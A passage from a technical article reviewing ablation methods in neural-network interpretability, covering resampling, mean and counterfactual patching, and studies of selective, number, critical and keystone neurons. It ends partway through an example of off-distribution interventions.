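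Resampling replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, to test whether it matters which input the activation came from. The measured effect combines deletion, which removes information about the current input, with spoofing, which inserts specific information about the wrong one. Resampling is a good test of a claim that a component is irrelevant, because an irrelevant component's value on any other input should work just as well.

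Counterfactual patching is a narrower test of whether a component carries the difference between two particular prompts, and it can show which answer the component makes more likely. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it for the main evaluations in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One argument for it is that, unlike noise or many constants, it gives each component only values that the component would have on some input. Patching several components together can still create a combination of values that no single input produces.

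### Reference data

Every method except zero ablation and adding noise of a fixed size needs reference data, and the result depends on which data we use. If we compute the mean of h1 from only inputs A and B, it is 2 instead of 3. Holding h1 at 2 gives an average squared change of 24.7 over all three inputs, compared with 13.3 for the full mean. In this example, using the wrong mean is slightly worse than resampling.

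In a language model, averaging over the wrong token positions can have a far larger effect. If a massive activation is 2,557 at the first of 4,096 tokens and zero at all the others, its mean over all positions is about 0.6. Replacing it with that mean would be almost the same as setting it to zero. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging only over tokens with massive activations, and separately for first tokens and later ones.

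A mean ablation keeps the information shared by the prompts used to compute the mean. García-Carrasco and colleagues averaged over prompts that all asked for an acronym, so the mean kept information such as the fact that a capital letter comes next. This makes sense for building a small model that only completes acronyms, but it doesn't show that the removed components play no part in recognizing the task. Averaging over general text would test that too, because the mean wouldn't contain the same information about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over altered versions of the task's prompts, so the mean keeps what the altered prompts share and leaves out what distinguishes them from the originals.

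In counterfactual patching, the edited prompt largely determines what we measure. In Mueller and colleagues' "Mary and John" example, replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model ranks the correct name above a random name, which is different from testing whether it produces the correct name. Their benchmark therefore fixes the edited prompts for each question, so that it tests every method the same way.

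In the example network, the effect of patching h1 depends on the edited input. On input A, (0, 3), h1 is 1 and the output is −8. If the edited input is (4, 3), patching raises h1 to 5 and the output to 0. If the edited input is (0, 1), h1 is 1 in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. This second test can't show whether h1 matters, because h1 depends only on x1 and the edit changed only x2.

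## What have ablation experiments found about individual neurons?

In most trained networks, silencing a single neuron barely changes overall performance. Researchers tend to find the neurons that matter when they measure something narrower, such as accuracy on one class of images, or when they ablate a few particular neurons together.

### Do neurons with a readable role matter more?

Some neurons are easy to interpret because they respond mainly to one recognizable thing, such as dogs or beds. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter more than others in three image classifiers: an MLP for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. In all their ablations, they clamped units at zero.

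Morcos and colleagues first tested whether networks that generalize well depend less on single units. To produce networks that couldn't generalize, they shuffled the labels of some or all of the training images. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them. They then clamped more and more units at zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer ablations than networks trained on the true labels, and were also more sensitive to random noise added to every unit. The researchers suggest that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use.

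The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Of 200 networks with the same architecture trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, the five that generalized best withstood more ablation than the five that generalized worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Choosing the training settings by robustness alone, with no test data, gave a network only about one percentage point less accurate than the best available.

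To measure how readable a unit is, they used a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, while a unit active only for dogs scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted its importance, which they measured as the rise in test loss when they clamped the unit. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. The researchers concluded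 that methods which explain networks through their most selective units may be misleading, but added that their results might not extend to selectivity for features such as textures.

#### Damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), measuring the accuracy lost on each class separately. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset with 365 types of scene. They silenced a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero. For a ReLU unit without batch normalization, this is the same as clamping it at zero.

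One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Since every class has the same number of test images, losing 23 points on one of the 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Another unit responds to waterfalls, and silencing it lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

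For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The largest of 365 class losses will be above zero by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in activation space, each of which mixes many units. The worst-class losses were smaller for random directions than for units. In a second test, they picked the units whose removal most damaged accuracy on a given class and silenced more and more of them. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average with five units silenced and by more than 40 with ten, whereas silencing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

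When Zhou and colleagues measured overall accuracy, they confirmed the earlier finding that ablating more selective units does less damage. When they measured accuracy on the worst-hit class, ablating more selective units did more damage. This is partly because clamping a unit at zero changes nothing for inputs where the unit was already inactive, so ablating a unit that is active for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Morcos and colleagues measured loss, which has no such limit, but they also averaged over all classes. The two sets of results are compatible. Selectivity helps to predict which classes an ablation will damage, but not how much it will damage the network overall.

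A unit's selectivity only partly predicts which class ablating it will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction among 365 classes, and it was right for 38% of the units in networks it hadn't been fitted to. The harm also depends on how the network was trained. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the harm to the worst-affected class when a unit in that layer was ablated, probably because dropout spreads the information about a class over more units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes and some not at all.

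### Can one or two neurons carry a specific skill?

#### Number units in a recurrent network

The clearest early example in language involves subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the units responsible for this agreement in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. An LSTM processes one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. This one had 1,300 units in two layers and was trained on Wikipedia. The researchers clamped each unit at zero in turn and checked how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

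Two units affected accuracy more than the others when ablated. The table gives accuracy for sentences like "the boy near the car greets", with 600 sentences in each row. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Subject | Second noun | Intact | Unit 776 at 0 | Unit 988 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | – | – |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
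| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Clamping unit 776 reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and clamping unit 988 only when it was singular. No other unit consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the hard sentences, where the two nouns differ in number. The selective effects of these two units are stronger evidence that they encode number than a large drop alone would be, because clamping a unit needed for general processing would affect singular and plural subjects alike.

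Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units store the number. An LSTM updates each memory cell C and computes the unit's output h as follows:

C_t = f_t × C_{t−1} + i_t × C̃_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(C_t)

C̃_t is the new information available at word t. The gates lie between 0 and 1: f controls how much of its content the cell keeps, i how much new information it takes in, and o how much it releases. In unit 988, the input gate i opens when the subject is singular and stays nearly shut at later nouns, while f stays close to 1 so that the cell keeps its content. The output gate o opens just before the verb. The cell should therefore hold little after a plural subject, which would explain why clamping the unit at zero makes little difference in those sentences.

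Clamping any single unit did no noticeable harm on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Units other than the two number units also track grammatical number, but only for a short time. A classifier that read the subject's number from all these other units worked for the first few words, then gave nearly the opposite of the right answer around the second noun, because those units track the number of the most recent noun. The two number units matter most when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, but they also help when several other words do. On sentences like "the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy", clamping the unit for the subject's number lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 80%.

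The ablation results depended on the test sentences, much as they depended on the measure in the image classifiers. On a standard set of sentences from real text, clamping unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but clamping unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 points. Someone testing only on that set would probably have missed unit 988, the singular unit.

Lakretz and colleagues separately searched for units whose activity follows the structure of the sentence, because they thought such units might signal to the number units when to store and release the subject's number (*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, 2020). One of the units they identified, unit 1150, has strong connections to the number units.

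#### Agreement units in transformers

Large transformers also seem to have units that matter for syntactic agreement, but the known sets are much bigger. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The units in this study are entries of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons.

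The experimenters used BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair contains one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units (675 to 1,310, depending on the model) whose activation size at the last token differed most reliably between the two kinds of sentence. They then ablated these units and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the other half of the pairs. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, with ablation of an equal number of random units as the control.

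| Units ablated | Replacement | Loss, selected units | Loss, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Setting the selected 1% of units to zero did 5.9 points more damage than setting a random 1% to zero. Setting units to the mean instead narrowed the gap to 2.1 points, almost entirely because ablating random units did more damage with the mean than with zero.

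However, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used an unusual mean in this experiment. They averaged over all units in all layers and gave every ablated unit that single number instead of its own average. In five of the models, the overall average was so close to zero that the two ablations were nearly the same, and only GPT2-XL and Gemma showed clearly different results. If random ablation did about the same damage as before in the other five, it must have lowered the scores of these two by roughly 14 more points on average. The narrower gap may therefore be due more to inserting an unsuitable value into two models than to the importance of the selected units.

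The effect also varied a great deal between models. Zeroing the selected 1% cost Gemma 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, but DeepSeek only 0.8.

The paper's main claim is that different types of agreement share units. Subject and verb ("the boy greets"), determiner and noun ("these boys"), and pronoun and antecedent ("the boys hurt themselves") shared 15% to 23% of their selected units, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other kinds of grammar. Two random sets of that size would share 1%. But the agreement units also had a 13% overlap with units selected for responding to a change of noun or verb that left the grammar intact, so some of the sharing may reflect sensitivity to unexpected words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each phenomenon by ablating its own set of units, so their ablations did not establish that the shared units matter for agreement.

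Ablating hundreds of residual stream entries lowered accuracy by eight points, a much smaller effect than one unit reducing accuracy to chance. Transformers may still have single neurons with specific roles. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, for instance, the true-or-false verdicts depended largely on one or two MLP neurons per model. The two projects looked at different units, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected theirs by how they responded to sentences, not by what happened when each was clamped.

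### Can a handful of neurons hold up a whole model?

#### Critical neurons

Two recent papers report that ablating a tiny number of neurons destroys all of a language model's abilities. In the first, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the embeddings of a short text and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting at the top of the ranking, they clamped one more neuron at zero at each step until the model's perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold.

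Ablating between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely damage the language models tested. These neurons were mostly outputs of the MLP's "down" matrix, which go straight into the residual stream, and were mostly in the outer layers. The damage varied widely between models. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating 45 neurons raised perplexity on WikiText from 7.4 to 101. In Gemma-7B, ablating three raised it from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero after ablation on all seven benchmarks tested, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions.

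For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues also ablated every subset of the four neurons they had found. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of neurons ablated.

| Neurons at zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
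| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, ablating any one of the four neurons raises perplexity by 1% to 3%. If these effects multiplied, ablating all four would raise perplexity to about 19.6, but the actual figure is about 80,000 times higher. A search that ablates one neuron at a time would have rated all four as unimportant. Qin and colleagues suggest that the neurons form a tightly connected group in which the remaining neurons can partly compensate for a missing one.

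Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Both damaged models have a higher perplexity than that. Losing information can't by itself make predictions worse than uniform guessing, so at least part of the damage is what Li and Janson call spoofing.

As controls, Qin and colleagues ablated up to 1,000 neurons in three of the largest models, choosing them at random, by activation size or by gradient size. Perplexity rose far less than when they ablated the critical neurons. They also repeated the main test at three levels of numerical precision and got almost the same perplexities. The precision test rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't rule out the main alternative to their further conclusion, that the neurons matter because their activations are extremely large, since a very large activation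 could have the same effect at any precision.

That possibility is worth testing because the result closely resembles the collapse that Sun and colleagues caused by setting massive activations to zero, and avoided by setting them to their mean. The critical neurons write directly to the residual stream, so they may produce the massive activations. Clamping each of these neurons to its mean at the relevant tokens would test that possibility directly.

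#### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) did try other replacement values. They looked for neurons that are strongly active whatever the task, counting as a neuron any single output of a weight matrix in the attention or MLP layers, before a nonlinearity. They used four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and mathematics in Chinese. Within each weight matrix, they kept the neurons with the largest average activation on all four prompts. They then clamped a growing share of these neurons at zero until the model failed, and called the resulting set keystone neurons.

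The sets of keystone neurons ranged from 22 in a small Llama model to over 11,000 in a model with 30 billion parameters, and usually made up less than 0.2% of a model's neurons. Repeating the search with different prompts on the same four subjects found mostly the same neurons, with an average overlap of 74% to 97% depending on the model. Setting the keystone neurons to zero reduced every model's score to zero on all four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), MATH500 (mathematics), MGSM (mathematics in several languages) and EvalPlus (coding). The table gives the controls for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 90 keystone neurons.

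| Intervention | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Keystone neurons at zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| As many random neurons at zero | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| As many neurons with large weights at zero | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| 14,272 random neurons at zero | 49.7% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| 144,064 random neurons at zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
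| Keystone neurons at their mean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keystone neurons at their value on the first generated token | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each keystone neuron replaced by a random one from the same matrix | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It took more than a thousand times as many random neurons to bring all four scores to zero. Ablating neurons with large weights did more damage than ablating random ones, especially in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it lowered the MATH500 score from 74.8% to 10.8%. Large weights may therefore explain part of the effect in that model, but not the complete collapse.

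Random ablation sometimes did damage too. In Qwen3-8B, silencing 126 random neurons (one in 10,000, and as many as there were keystone neurons) lowered MATH500 from 94.2% to 63.8%, although MMLU didn't fall. This sensitivity to random ablation makes the MATH500 score an unreliable measure of what any particular neurons do.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about 25%, and a model that scores zero isn't giving usable answers. It may have lost its knowledge, or it may just be unable to complete a response in the required form. Perplexity also rose sharply in most models, but in Qwen3-8B it rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 on C4, a collection of web text, so that model could still predict ordinary text fairly well even though it failed every question.

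The collapse under mean replacement is surprising, because Ji and colleagues also found that keystone neurons have large activations that vary relatively little, so replacing them with their means should change little. They conclude that the model depends on the exact activation at each token. In support, they multiplied the outputs of all keystone neurons in two Qwen2.5 models by the same factor, and performance fell steeply whether the factor was above or below 1. Another possible explanation is that the means were computed over the tokens of generated responses, whereas massive activations mostly occur at the first token of the input. If some keystone neurons produce those massive activations, the mean would not have matched their activation at that token.

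### Where the experiments agree and conflict

In all of these networks, a neuron's apparent importance depends on the test. Ablating the bed unit hardly changes overall accuracy, ablating the singular unit hardly changes accuracy on ordinary sentences, and zeroing one of the four critical neurons in the small Llama models has little effect unless the other three are zeroed too. A small effect in one test is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does nothing.

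The findings on critical and keystone neurons are harder to reconcile. Qin and colleagues found that ranking neurons by activation size failed to locate the critical ones, yet Ji and colleagues used activation size to find keystone neurons. But the rankings differed because Ji and colleagues compared neurons only within the same matrix and kept those that ranked highly on all four prompts. The two papers also count neurons differently, so their figures for the share of neurons a model depends on can't be compared. Ji and colleagues count about 1.2 million in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while the proportions reported by Qin and colleagues imply about 226 million in a model of the same size.

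Six models appear in both papers, so their results can be compared more directly. The table shows perplexity on C4 before and after clamping each set of neurons at zero.

| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity | Keystone neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 22 → 1,080,000 | 69 | 21 → 53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 21 → 1,410,000 | 42 | 12 → 779 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 49 → 1,190 | 563 | 69 → 521 |
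| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 13 → 76,100 | 1,077 | 12 → 18,824 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 36 → 3,700 | 2,090 | 27 → 7,068 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 23 → 255,000 | 126 | 33 → 20,981 |

The keystone sets are larger in all six models, but clamping them raised perplexity less in five. In the smallest model, clamping 3 critical neurons raised perplexity about 48,000-fold, while clamping 69 keystone neurons raised it 2.5-fold. The two papers also report somewhat different perplexities for the unmodified models, so they didn't measure in exactly the same way, but that can't explain a gap this large. Clamping a keystone set that contained all three critical neurons would probably do at least comparable damage. The two methods therefore probably found at least partly different neurons, and neither set is likely to be the one small group on which the model depends.

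## When does an ablation result mislead?

When ablating a neuron makes a behaviour fail, the result supports the claim that the network needed that neuron for the behaviour, on the inputs tested and with the replacement value used. Researchers often draw the stronger conclusion that the neuron performs the behaviour. Ablating one neuron tests only whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it, and even this test can mislead. Testing whether the neuron is sufficient requires keeping it, ablating the others that might produce the behaviour, and checking whether the behaviour survives.

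### Damage to every task

If ablating a neuron lowers a model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 20%, the neuron may help specifically with arithmetic, or the model may need it for everything. We can only tell which by testing the ablated model on other tasks.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the "Mary and John" task and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the experimenters estimated every unit's effect and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept in at least half of the examples. The experimenters then clamped each circuit at zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks, using examples they had set aside.

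The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus the average it loses from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives this gap in percentage points for two methods of scoring units, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between a prompt and its edited copy, and RelP uses a modified backward pass. "Coverage" is the median share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

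| Units | Scoring | Coverage | Gap, clamped at zero | Gap, clamped at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

When circuits were made of whole heads and layers, ablating another task's circuit damaged a task nearly as much as ablating its own. A random control wouldn't have revealed this, because on most tasks ablating the EAP-IG circuit did far more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. A researcher who tested only addition could easily have taken the addition circuit for a mechanism of addition. The circuits also depended more on the scoring method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits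 for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Neurons were much more specific, but not completely. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks by 55% to 72%, and ablating another task's neurons still reduced it by 26% to 31%. These circuits averaged 2,242 neurons, so we can infer little about any single neuron from this result. The low coverage also means that most of the neurons that mattered for one example didn't recur across the task.

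The "Mary and John" task was an exception, because clamping its neuron circuit at zero left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. It ablated sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space found by a separately trained network. Ablating the 256 features shared across examples again left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. A drop of 12 nats makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. The shared features probably encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

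### When either of two neurons is enough

A neuron can also look irrelevant when the network does use it. Suppose neurons P and Q each output 0 or 1, and a later layer combines them in one of two ways:

OR: y = ReLU(P + Q) − ReLU(P + Q − 1)

AND: y = ReLU(P + Q − 1)

The OR output is 1 if at least one neuron is on, and the AND output is 1 only if both are. The table shows what happens on an input that turns both on.

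| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Output, both intact | 1 | 1 |
| P clamped at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q clamped at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both clamped at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

In the OR case, either neuron is sufficient, so ablating them one at a time gives both a score of zero. Only ablating them together shows that the output depends on them. In the AND case, both neurons are necessary, so ablating them one at a time gives each a score of 1. These scores add up to 2, although the output can only fall by 1. GPT-2 Small's backup heads and the four critical neurons in the small Llama models resemble the OR case, though imperfectly.

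The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the output fairly among the neurons. To calculate it, we ablate the neurons one after another in some order, note how much the output falls with each ablation, and average each neuron's drop over all possible orders. In the OR case, ablating P lowers the output by 0 if P goes first and by 1 if it goes second, so its value is 0.5. In the AND case, the drops are 1 and 0, and the average is again 0.5.

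The Shapley value corrects both errors but doesn't distinguish OR from AND. To tell them apart, we need the interaction between the two neurons, which is the value of the pair treated as one unit, minus each neuron's value when the other is already ablated. This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for AND. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the neurons contribute more together than separately.

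#### A neuron that looked irrelevant

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied these measures to a 19-neuron network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had designed its connections. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play.

Silencing neuron 0, whose output means "do nothing", barely changed the score. Yet removing neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. This connection is inhibitory and keeps the neuron quiet when an input neuron, called −4, excites it. Without this inhibition, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. Silencing neuron 0 entirely, or cutting its input from −4 along with its self-connection, prevents this and play continues. A similar phenomenon in neurology is the Sprague effect, in which a second brain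 lesion restores an ability that the first one removed.

Neuron 0 ranked first by Shapley value, and its connection to itself accounted for most of its importance, while the input from −4 had a negative value. It's not obvious that this ranking is right, since the network plays about as well without neuron 0. A single ablation measures what an otherwise intact network loses. The Shapley value averages over versions of the network with many other parts missing, and most of those versions would never exist in normal use. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that the value doesn't reveal what a neuron computes. They found the mechanism by examining the connections the ranking singled out.

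The number of possible joint ablations also rises quickly with the number of neurons. A network of 19 neurons has 524,288 combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons, and only 100 for the interactions. The language model with the fewest MLP neurons of the five in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has 229,376, or about 26 billion pairs. In practice, researchers have to restrict joint ablation to a small set of candidates or treat groups of neurons as single units.

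Grouping also helps when neurons are redundant. If any one of 100 neurons is enough, each has a Shapley value of only 0.01. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares such neurons to the string section of an orchestra. The other players usually cover for one who is missing, so each has a small value, but the concert would suffer badly if the whole section were missing.

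### Several functions in one neuron

P and Q might instead carry two quantities, one in the sum of their outputs and the other in the difference. If P outputs 4 and Q outputs 2, the sum is 6 and the difference is 2. Clamping P at zero changes the sum to 2 and the difference to −2. If one behaviour depends on the sum and another on the difference, both change, and a researcher who tests only one of them will think that P affects only that behaviour.

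Removing the direction that weights P and Q equally changes their sum but not their difference, so only the behaviour that depends on the sum changes. Here a direction represents the function, rather than any single neuron. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with some interference between them. Researchers call this superposition.

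The right direction is hard to find. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, distributed alignment search. The method learns an invertible matrix W that converts the activations h into new coordinates z = Wh. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to a hypothesized variable, such as "the subject is plural". The method replaces those coordinates with their values on another input, converts back to h, and adjusts W until the model's output matches what the new value should produce. Replacing a single neuron's activation is the special case in which W is the identity matrix and only one coordinate is replaced.

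A search for directions that change the output can find ones that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work in which one direction affected nothing and another never varied in ordinary runs, but a combination of the two changed the model's behaviour. A direction found this way therefore needs the same checks as a neuron.

Switching from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features doesn't necessarily solve the specificity problem either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific to their tasks as neurons, with average gaps of 28.3% of the intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. However, the feature circuits had only about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits.

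### Did the network have to learn that neuron?

Ablating a dog-selective neuron can show that a trained network depends on it, but not whether a network has to develop such a neuron to recognize dogs. The other weights developed while that neuron was present, so removing it afterwards can hurt performance even if the same training could have produced an equally good network without it.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training instead. They used nearly the same class selectivity index as Morcos and colleagues, which is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. They averaged it over the units in each layer, then over layers, and added the result to the training loss:

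loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Because the index is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the weights to change it. The experiment used 20 networks per setting, each trained with a different random seed.

Reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy significantly in every model and dataset tested.

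The penalty reduced selectivity in directions that combine several units, as well as in single units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective directions they could find, because the networks might have moved selectivity from single units into such directions, where the index wouldn't detect it.

This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective units. It doesn't show which units an ordinary network uses, because the penalty produces a different network. A network trained without the penalty may well depend on its selective units, as the class-by-class ablations of Zhou and colleagues suggest. The penalty also acts on all units together, so the experiment can't show whether training would have needed one particular neuron. The experiment tested selectivity for whole classes, not for simpler features such as edges.

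### The microprocessor

Most of these objections apply to a well-known experiment on a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors running three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They ablated each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

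| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. By the usual reasoning, the 186 transistors in the second row would include "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use.

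The ablation method in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" helps explain how a transistor can look specific to one game. The paper forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on. This clamps the transistor rather than removing it, so it changes nothing at moments when the transistor would have been on anyway. A transistor would therefore look specific to Pitfall if only Pitfall's start-up needed it to be off at some moment. Forcing transistors off might well have produced a different list of game-specific transistors.

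The experiment also weakens the double dissociation argument, which many researchers find persuasive. The argument is that if one lesion impairs task X but not Y, and another impairs Y but not X, the two parts are dedicated to different tasks. The game-specific transistors fit this pattern, as do the singular and plural units that Lakretz and colleagues found. The conclusion about those units is better supported because the researchers also examined the units' gates and memory cells.

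Researchers disagree about what the microprocessor study lacked. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had kept repeating one operation, or if they had known to look for adders. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise says the study lacked a prior theory of which structures play which roles, rather than data. Fakhar and Hilgetag blame lesioning one element at a time. They didn't test their own method, which uses Shapley values, on the microprocessor. The chip's transistors form about six million pairs, before counting larger combinations, and Shapley values alone wouldn't have identified an adder.

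The suggestion about simpler tasks is the easiest to apply to neural networks, because researchers can choose inputs that differ in only one respect, as in the sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. The comparison with a chip also has limits. Engineers designed the processor to run any program, so its parts are general-purpose by design. Whether a trained network's neurons are equally general is a question for experiments such as those in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

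### States that never occur in an ordinary run

Clamping a neuron to a value it often takes can still put the network in a state that no input produces, because that value may never occur together with the other neurons' values. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first neuron's value from one with the second neuron's value from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that such mismatches exist for almost any shape. The exception is a box aligned with the neurons' axes, in which every combination of values occurs.

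Grant and colleagues found these mismatches in practice when they examined three common interventions, including distributed alignment search and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. All three produced activations that differed more from natural activations than two samples of natural activations differed from each other. This doesn't by itself show that conclusions from these methods are wrong.

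#### Waking a silent unit

They also built a small network in which such an intervention does mislead. It has four activations, r1 to r4, and three later units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75r1 + 0.25r2 + 0.5r4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(r2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(r1 + r2 − r3 − r4)

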